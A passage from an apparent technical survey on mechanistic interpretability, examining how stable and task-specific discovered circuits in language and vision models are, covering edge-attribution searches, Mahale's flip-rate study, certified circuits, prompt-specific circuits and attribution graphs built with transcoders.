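Searches that don't rank gradient estimates are unstable too. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens. For each kind of object, such as a zebra, they used 128 photographs and made a corrupted version of each by cutting out the object and filling in the gap. The circuits they found for the same object from different image samples had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8.

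Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model. The overlap alone does not show this, because random differences between the samples could produce the same result. Repeating the searches with more images would help distinguish between the two explanations, because sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Changing the settings

Researchers can also get different circuits from the same prompts by changing how they search. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so more than 98% of the edges were unimportant in every search. The circuits differed much more in which of the 464 edges they included. About half appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and only a handful in more than 80%.

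Some settings made no difference. For IOI in GPT-2 small, three versions of EAP-IG-inputs that averaged scores or replaced activations differently found the same 20 edges. EAP-IG-activations found a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with those 20, though its error was similar (10%, compared with 11% or 12%). In the instruction-trained Llama model, a Greater-Than circuit with 10 edges and 20% error shared only three edges with another that had 28 edges and 19% error.

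Mahale studied what this could mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system" and assesses the measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. The passages that Mahale quotes do not mention circuits, but a provider might offer one as part of its explanation. That circuit would be of little use as evidence if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have filed an incompatible one.

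Mahale tested every combination of the following choices on GPT-2 small and IOI, taking each option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that the search uses to score edges | 6 |
| Ablation method, with its corrupted prompts where it uses any | 22 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for choosing the circuit's size | 3 |

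These give 15,840 combinations. Mahale had also planned to include a seventh objective, but the software crashed every time he tried it. No circuit met the threshold for 8,279 of the combinations. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, and the median Jaccard overlap between pairs of these circuits was only 4%.

Differences in size account for much of this. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000, the two most common sizes in Mahale's results, can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Given the number of circuits of each size, 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained. The median therefore mainly shows that the settings led to circuits of very different sizes.

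### Turning circuits into statements

Mahale also used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. Each statement records where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The most common statement, at 41%, described a distributed circuit mostly in early layers. The next most common, at 28%, described a sparse circuit mostly in late layers.

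The main measure was the flip rate, the share of pairs of combinations that lead to different statements. A flip rate can be high even when most analysts agree. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 53%. Across all of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum possible rate of about 89% for nine different statements.

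Mahale proposes counting a statement as fit to file only if it is the most common one and at least 80% of reasonable analyses support it. Stricter versions of the rule require up to 95%. The most common statement here had half the support needed to meet the 80% threshold.

Even when all analysts used the same evaluation metric, the flip rate was 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice instead lowered the flip rate by at most about 3 percentage points. Fixing the sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points, because every other setting still varied.

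The strictest control compared only circuits with the same number of edges and removed size from the statement, leaving only the part of the model. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the searches found circuits that were more consistent than chance.

This 27% is an average over two very different groups. When Mahale broke down a similar measure by size, every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. These circuits reach so much of the model that the statement carries little information about them. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, about 45% of same-sized pairs disagreed. The overall average therefore greatly understates the uncertainty for an analyst who files a compact circuit.

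Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run and so could not have adjusted the thresholds or the program for writing statements to fit the results. But the study has one author and covers one model and one task. A repeat on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model is planned.

The discards were also spread very unevenly across the metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, yielded a circuit for 99.7% of the combinations that used it. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works by itself, did so for only 22%. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the circuits instead of the intended 25%. As with other removal tests, a circuit can pass this one and still fail a faithfulness test.

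A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size got about 51% of answers right, which is close to guessing. A careful auditor would probably reject them. The 73.2% figure describes disagreement among combinations of published settings, so it may overstate how often two careful auditors would disagree.

### Whether the differing circuits behave alike

Mahale tested whether the different circuits were interchangeable by recording which prompts each one answered correctly. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and so cannot be different samples of one mechanism.

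This appears to contradict Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges could do each other's work, a pattern they called phantom specialization. But the two studies compared different things:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Search and evaluation settings |
| Models and main task | Five Pythia models, copying a word | GPT-2 small, IOI |
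| Test of similarity | Average accuracy on the prompts behind another circuit | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |

Both results can hold at once. Suppose two circuits each answer 90 of 100 prompts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will typically both be right on 81 prompts and both wrong on 1, so they agree on 82. This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet either circuit could replace the other without lowering average accuracy.

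Kappa is also not very informative for circuits that barely work, because two circuits that guess will agree no more often than chance. Mahale's largest circuits are more informative, since their accuracy reached 95%, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. The successful circuits therefore made their few mistakes on different prompts. This might mean that they used different mechanisms, or that different ablations disrupted the same mechanism in different ways.

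The comparison also requires running both circuits on the same prompts with the same ablation. Mahale varies both across the grid and does not say whether the agreement test held them constant. If it did not, kappa could be close to zero even for two circuits with identical edges. Until a study compares only faithful circuits under identical conditions, the low kappa is weak evidence against a common mechanism. Makou's team has stronger evidence for a common mechanism, including results from swapping activations in the intact model, but only for circuits found with similar settings.

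### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* tries to guarantee stability in advance. Its method can be added to any search and decides separately on each component, which may be a neuron or an edge:

1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
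4. Include a component if a statistical test shows that its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Exclude it if the share of votes against it is above τ.
5. Abstain on all other components, which also keeps them out of the circuit.

The guarantee relies on the deletions. Suppose someone replaces r examples in the dataset. All r of the changed examples will be missing from a random subsample with probability pʳ, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacements can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started with a share above τ is sure to keep its majority if

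τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r and rounding down gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, replacing one example can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority. Replacing two could lower it to 0.31, so the radius is 1. The same formula covers adding or deleting examples.

*Certified Circuits* describes the whole circuit as unchanged by any edits within the radius, but its proof shows only that no certified component loses its majority. Suppose a component's share falls from 0.96 to 0.56 after one edit. It keeps its majority but no longer passes the threshold of 0.95, so a new run would leave it out. A component on which the method had abstained could also rise above the threshold and enter the circuit. The method therefore rules out a reversal from "include" to "exclude", or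 the other way round, but the circuit can still change.

In the main experiments on images, the radius was 1. On GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, it ranged from 8 to 59. A radius of 59 is large for a dataset of 100, but it required p = 0.99, which leaves each run with one prompt on average. An edge then passes only if the search selects it on almost any handful of prompts.

This produced smaller circuits. For IOI, the certified circuit and the ordinary EAP-IG circuit both answered every held-out prompt correctly, but the certified one needed 12.9% of the edges, which is still about 4,200, and the ordinary one needed 30%. For Greater-Than, the certified circuit needed 1% and the ordinary one 4%. The researchers tried several values of p and τ for each task and reported the best, which gave their method some advantage.

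More data made the certificates easier to obtain. In the image classifier ResNet-101, circuits with a radius of 11 or more lost accuracy when the dataset had 50 images per class. With 1,000 images, certified circuits with a radius of 59 were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five sets of test images. In a related experiment with radii up to 11, the method abstained on as many as 50% to 75% of components with 50 images, but on fewer than 30% with 500.

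The computing time depends on the search method. Running the search 1,000 times on ResNet-101 would take about 1,007 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single run. Storing each image's scores and repeating only the averaging and selection reduced this to 2.4 seconds. The shortcut should also work for EAP-IG, which scores each pair of prompts separately. ACDC and Edge Pruning select edges using the dataset as a whole, so they would probably need 1,000 full searches.

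A certificate also doesn't show that a circuit is right. *Certified Circuits* reports that abstaining tends to remove incidental features, such as neurons that respond to hands and wrists in a circuit for recognising digital watches. That works when some photographs show a watch without a wrist. If every photograph included a wrist, the wrist neurons could win nearly every vote. Certification can also miss a consistent error in the scores. If integrated gradients overrated branch B on every prompt, as in the earlier two-branch example, and the circuit had room for only one branch, B would be selected in all 1,000 runs and the method would certify it.

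## Whether one task has one circuit

Researchers who report "the circuit" for a task assume that the model uses one mechanism for all the prompts that people group under that task. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual procedure never tests this assumption and could not return two circuits if it were false. Because each run averages over all the prompts, a search can return the same circuit every time even if the model handles half of them one way and half another.

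### One circuit from two tasks

To see what a search does when the assumption is false, Rai's team mixed prompts from two tasks. One was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, which requires the model to remember what goes with what, as in "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each task alone and with an equal mixture, and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

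| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Someone who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with other ways of scoring edges.

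The three circuits are about the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores just as well on addition. This suggests that the addition circuit probably had many unnecessary edges. But even the smallest faithful circuit for the mixed dataset would need both mechanisms, so a minimality test would not reveal the mixture either.

### Variants of a single task

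Few people would count problems about sums and problems about boxes as one task, so Rai and colleagues also wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks: addition, entity binding, IOI and sequence completion (continuing a sequence the model has already seen). The variants changed the prompt's complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) or subject matter (letters instead of names).

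The researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. A circuit failed if it scored below the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test scores. The table shows counts of variant pairs across three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
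| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. For sequence completion, every circuit worked on every variant.

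One-way transfers are hard to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two failed on sums of three. This could happen if the model has a single mechanism and shorter sums don't use all of it. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell gradually with distance, reaching 0.41 for the first and eighth. This gradual change makes it hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins.

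The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. But Rai's team estimated the noise by resampling only the test prompts. A second circuit for the same variant, found from 600 new prompts, might also score lower than the first, so even these pairs need that control. Comparing edges doesn't show whether the mechanisms are separate, because the median Jaccard index was similar for pairs that failed both ways (0.45), transferred one way (0.55) and transferred both ways (0.54).

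### Sorting prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose adding a step to the usual procedure, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version of it works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers and group prompts with similar numbers.
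4. Run an ordinary search on each group.

When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, the method divided IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, four of which contained only IOI. The four IOI circuits were faithful on IOI and close to useless on sequence completion, and the other three showed the reverse. In a control that divided the prompts at random, each group contained both tasks, and its circuit worked on both.

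The results within a task are weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed both ways, the method put 87% to 100% of prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. In four of the seven cases, the groups' circuits worked on clearly different prompts, but random groups also showed some division of this kind in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find clearer divisions than random grouping.

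The faithfulness test matters more here than differences in edges, because the same edge scores determine both the groups and their circuits. The circuits will usually contain different edges even if the groups are arbitrary. To separate variants of one task, Rai's team had to set the number of groups in advance, because their automatic rule split the prompts too finely. Researchers can therefore use the method to help check a suspected difference, but not yet to find out how many mechanisms a task has. Rai's team treats the groups as hypotheses and leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

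### Templates with almost no edges in common

Rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit even more than these variants did. Wu and colleagues used CEAP, their version of EAP-IG, to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group but almost no shared edges across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

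*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern. It traces an IOI circuit for every prompt that a model answers correctly and finds that the circuits cluster by prompt format. It represents each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. That circuit comes from a real prompt, so it avoids the blending that averaging over prompts can cause. The paper also finds that mGPT, a multilingual model, uses some signals for IOI that are shared between languages and others that are specific to one language.

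Even the order of the names in a prompt can change the circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared the circuits for two IOI prompts, one beginning "When Mary and John" and the other "When John and Mary". The circuits were made of learned features instead of whole heads. Both agreed closely with the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but they differed from each other in some details of how their parts connect.

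Low overlap between circuits does not prove that the model computes the answer differently, as Makou and colleagues' experiments on common and rare words showed. Most of the evidence from Wu's team concerns overlap and edge rankings, but they also report one case in which a circuit from one prompt had the wrong effect on another. Patching it to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. A single case does not show how often this happens. Rai's team ran one template's circuit on another, which is a more informative test.

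A broad description of an algorithm can also leave out something that the model uses on other prompts. The IOI circuit is supposed to find the repeated name and suppress it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) considers what this algorithm would do if the prompt also repeated the right answer. If both names occurred twice, the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them. If Mary, the right answer, occurred three times and John twice, it would suppress Mary and wrongly answer "John".

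When Wang and colleagues tried prompts of the first kind, GPT-2 small made many more errors than usual but still did much better than guessing. Either the model has another way to distinguish the names, or the description of the circuit is incomplete.

### A circuit for a single prompt

If circuits depend on a prompt's wording, researchers can make a narrower claim. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the edges that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. This is useful when someone wants to know why a model gave a particular answer, such as a medical recommendation.

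Ordinary searches do badly at finding a circuit from a single prompt. On IOI, 1,000-edge circuits found from single prompts recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on those prompts, while a circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces.

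The usual faithfulness score is also unstable on single prompts, so Wu and Barez replace it with this one:

NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m₀|, 1)

NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness, m(G) and m(C) are the results for the full model and the circuit, and m₀ is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt. On one MMLU question, m(G) was −0.04, m(C) was 0.10 and m₀ was −0.16. The usual score was 2.15, but NDF was 0 because the circuit's error of 0.14 was larger than the gap of 0.12 between the full model's two results. NDF stays between 0 and 1, but a small error can still lower it sharply when corrupting the prompt barely changes the full model's result.

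To find better circuits, Wu and Barez write nine paraphrases of a question, run a search on each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit that scores best on the original. On MMLU questions, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) found this way had an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found using only the original question needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same score.

This procedure uses the same prompt to choose the winning circuit and to measure its success. One prompt gives only one number to match, so at least one of ten circuits might come close by luck. To check this, Wu and Barez compared the 500-edge circuits for one IOI prompt and its paraphrases with a circuit found from 1,000 prompts. All of them shared 66 edges, whereas two random sets of 500 edges would share about eight, so the winning circuits are probably not just lucky collections of edges.

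They also tested whether the score predicts anything useful. On 32 prompts that brought out gender bias in GPT-2 small, they removed gender-related features they had found in the circuits. Removing the features found in each prompt's highest-NDF circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-NDF circuit.

These results are weaker evidence that each prompt has its own mechanism. For IOI, the "paraphrases" were other prompts chosen at random from the dataset, yet searching on them often produced a better circuit for the original prompt than searching on the prompt itself. This would be surprising if every prompt used a different mechanism, but less so if the prompts share most of a mechanism and the search detects it unreliably from any one of them.

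### Whether a general circuit exists

Wu and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of templates and nobody can test them all. Someone who edits the known circuits also can't be sure how the model will behave on an untested template.

But an unlimited number of templates doesn't require unlimited circuits. The subject-verb agreement templates in their experiment fell into only two groups. If new templates kept falling into these groups, two circuits might cover most of the task. Researchers could test this by writing new templates after finding the circuits and checking how often an existing circuit is faithful on them.

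Some of the variation may come from treating all token positions alike. Most searches keep or remove an edge at every position in the prompt. Suppose an edge raises the logit difference by 0.3 at the second name and lowers it by 0.3 at the last word. Its total score is 0, so the search drops it even though it matters in both places. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) extend EAP to score edges separately at different positions. Positions don't line up across prompts of different lengths, so their method uses a schema, which labels stretches of text that play the same role, such as the subject. They report a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness.

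Position-aware circuits could partly address cases such as Qwen's entity-binding circuits, which depended on where in the list the item appeared. A schema shows which words correspond, but the model may still process them differently. For example, an active sentence and a passive one can have the same labels but need different edges. Scoring positions separately also multiplies the number of edges to choose from.

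Wu's team suggests defining a task by the model's behaviour instead, as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make "one task, one circuit" true by definition, but the resulting tasks might not match anything people want to explain or edit. It would also require a reliable way to decide when two prompts use the same circuit.

They also argue that a model with one circuit for all templates would be more intelligent, because it would have found a shorter description of the task. They tested whether training models to have mostly zero weights would lead them to use a single circuit. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the overlap did not show that the model had merged its mechanisms for one task.

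*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) connects the same idea to performance. It formally defines circuit stability as how consistently a model applies one circuit across different inputs. In three case studies, stability or its absence helped to predict aspects of how well the model generalised. For instance, a model that used a different circuit for longer sums might have learned the short ones without a general method for addition. But Rai and colleagues used only tasks that each model did reasonably well, and still found variants whose circuits failed to transfer. An unstable model can therefore get the right answers with several mechanisms, though it may be harder to predict what it will do on a new kind of prompt.

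### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

The same circuit can also serve several tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks: IOI, addition, true-or-false logic, questions about colours, and the easy and hard science questions from ARC. For each prompt, it selects the highest-scoring 10% of components, and a task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

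The specificity test compares how much accuracy on a task drops when its own circuit is removed with the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 58 on average. The specificity gap is then 2 points. A gap near 0 means that a task depends on its own circuit about as much as on the circuits for other tasks.

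| Units | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

RelP (relevance patching) is a variation of EAP that replaces the gradient with another way of tracing importance back through the layers. The neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG.

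The larger components in a circuit depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. An analyst could thus mistake a method's bias toward certain components for a feature of the task.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. Seventeen components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One of these mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it has a general role. The findings also held under mean ablation, which matters because zero-ablating whole MLP blocks might damage almost any task.

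Some circuits may still contain a part specific to their task. In another test, the researchers kept only components selected for every prompt and separated those shared by two tasks' circuits from those found in only one. Removing the shared components usually did the most damage. Addition was the exception, as removing the components found only in its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the apparently specific components did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself, or more.

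Earlier work treated shared components more favourably. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found a sub-circuit shared by related sequence-continuation tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations, and showed that these circuits could be combined to represent more complex operations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that two tasks can share a component without sharing an algorithm, because every task may need that component. Ablating it on a third, unrelated task would help distinguish the two explanations.

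This objection applies less clearly to attention heads than to MLP blocks. The 78% figure counts heads, and in Llama only three heads were shared by all six tasks. Combining circuits is also a stronger test than comparing their parts. If two circuits together can carry out an operation that needs both, they probably contain more than components that keep the model working in general.

### The same task in different models

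A circuit is more useful if it also describes other models, or the same model after further training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the attention heads doing a given job could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and that models of different sizes had similar algorithms. The exact list of heads may therefore be the least general part of a circuit.

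*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the differences between models. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, which other researchers had trained from scratch using one recipe but a different random seed for each. All six models chose the right name on at least 98.9% of IOI prompts.

For each model, He and colleagues took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They replaced the activations of each subset at the last token with those from a prompt that had a different right answer, and counted a success if the model switched to that prompt's answer. They then looked for the smallest subset that succeeded on more than 90% or 95% of the pairs.

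| Model | Success of best pair | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Smallest set for 90% (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate models have different circuits. The comparison with OpenAI's model can't show that chance alone causes this, because that model's training differed in more than the random seed. Comparing the five copies with each other is fairer, and they are quite similar. At the 90% level, each needs two heads, one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The heads' index numbers differ, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The copies need different numbers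 of heads only at the 95% level.

That difference may not mean a different algorithm. In one copy, the number of heads needed for 95% rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. The differences between seeds are therefore no larger than the changes within one model over time, which fits the view that the algorithm can stay the same while the division of work between heads changes.

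He and colleagues also measure something narrower than a faithful circuit. Because the rest of the model keeps running, a successful set only has to carry enough information to switch the answer, and other parts of the model can compute that information. The three heads in OpenAI's model are all S-inhibition heads in the circuit Wang and colleagues found. Changing which name these heads suppress is enough to change the answer, but they still depend on earlier heads to detect the repetition and on later heads to copy the name.

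This helps explain why the sets remain small in larger models. He and colleagues ran similar tests on seven instruction-trained models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using IOI, multiple-choice questions and questions about capital cities. In every combination they tested, seven heads or fewer were enough for 90% success. The number did not consistently grow with model size. For capital cities, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three, two and three heads, respectively.

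Comparisons like these can require many prompts when a set is close to the cut-off. He's team designed a statistical test that limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. Confirming that two heads were enough at the 90% level typically took 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, and about 73,000 for seed 343, whose best pair succeeded 90.5% of the time. Testing every candidate set on 100 prompts and accepting any that scored above the cut-off was much less reliable. When the best set was half a percentage point below the cut-off, this method accepted a set 38% of the time. A study with a few hundred prompts could therefore report that two models need different numbers of heads when they don't.

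## Whether finer units or sparser models give better circuits

Circuits for unrelated tasks share so many components partly because each component does several jobs. An MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and a circuit made of whole blocks keeps or removes all of them together. If 30 of those neurons help with addition and 40 others help with grammar, a circuit for either task has to include the whole block, and ablating the block damages both tasks. A better search method can't fix this, because the graph has no smaller parts to choose from.

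Splitting the blocks into neurons helps only partly, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often explain this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network can distinguish the concepts if only one is present at a time, but each neuron responds to more than one of them.

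One remedy is to describe an existing model's activations in finer units. The other is to train a model so that each of its parts has fewer functions.

### Features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a longer vector f and then tries to rebuild x from it:

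f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, which ideally is active only when a particular recognisable concept is present. In the example above, an SAE could learn three features, one for each combination of the two neurons.

A transcoder has a similar form, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

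Finer units don't guarantee small circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that an earlier method that built circuits from SAE features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, uses a cross-layer transcoder to draw a graph of a model's computation on a single prompt. The researchers applied it to an 18-layer language model. The method works as follows:

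1. Train the transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks, and put it in their place. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record how much each head attends to each token and how the model rescales its activations, and fix these values in the replacement model.
3. Subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output at each layer and position. Add the difference back as an error node.
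4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on the other features and on the output logits.
5. Remove the least influential nodes and edges until the rest account for a chosen share of the total influence on the output.

Because step 2 fixes the attention, step 4 needs only multiplication and addition. Otherwise, changing a feature could also change where a head attends, and the feature's effect would not be proportional to its activation. With the attention fixed, each head copies information in set proportions. Suppose a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 2, and a head at the last token gives half its attention to the feature's position. The head's weights pass 0.6 of the signal to a feature that promotes "Austin". The direct effect is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If other heads connect the same two features, the experimenter adds their effects.

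### What an attribution graph is faithful to

With the error nodes included, the replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the chosen prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the graph is a good explanation. Suppose an MLP block raises the right answer's logit by 3 and the transcoder predicts 2. The error node supplies the missing 1. If the transcoder predicted 0, the error node would supply all 3 and the output would still match, but the graph would explain nothing about the block. Without the error nodes, the replacement model's outputs matched the original model's in only about half of cases.

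Fixing the attention also leaves out why a head attends where it does. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John". An attribution graph takes that attention as given, so it can show that the model copies "Mary" but not why it copies that name rather than "John". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns by interactions between features. Gao and colleagues regard this as progress, but report that the computation is usually spread over many heads, so the explanation is rarely simple.

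Each graph also covers only one prompt, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately. Reading a feature's connections from the weights once and applying them to any prompt would be more useful, but Gao and colleagues describe these cross-prompt connections as too noisy for that.

The best way to check an attribution graph is to raise or lower a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents an open-source library for making these graphs, including tools for such interventions. Anthropic's researchers have reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this figure reflects their own judgement and does not measure faithfulness.

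### Comparing graphs with different amounts of pruning

The size of an attribution graph depends on how much the researcher prunes it. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) proposes pruning the same graph with several thresholds and keeping only the edges that survive every time. In an example with three settings, the thresholds are the shares of cumulative influence that the remaining nodes and edges must cover. "Influence retained" is the share of the full graph's influence on the output that still flows through the kept edges.

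| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.6 for nodes, 0.95 for edges | 625 | 0.78 |
| Thresholds 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Thresholds 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Edges in at least one of the three | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Edges in all three | 625 | 0.78 |

Parekh emphasises that the edges common to all three graphs form a circuit about 40 times smaller than the combined one. This circuit has as many edges as the smallest of the three graphs, so it must be that graph. Lower thresholds keep a subset of the edges that higher ones keep, so using the lowest thresholds alone would have produced the same circuit.

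The circuit has some causal support. Parekh damaged the original model's activations at random, then restored them at some of the layers and positions the circuit uses. This recovered more of the correct answer's logit than restoring comparable positions outside the circuit. The test supports the choice of positions but doesn't check the edges between them.

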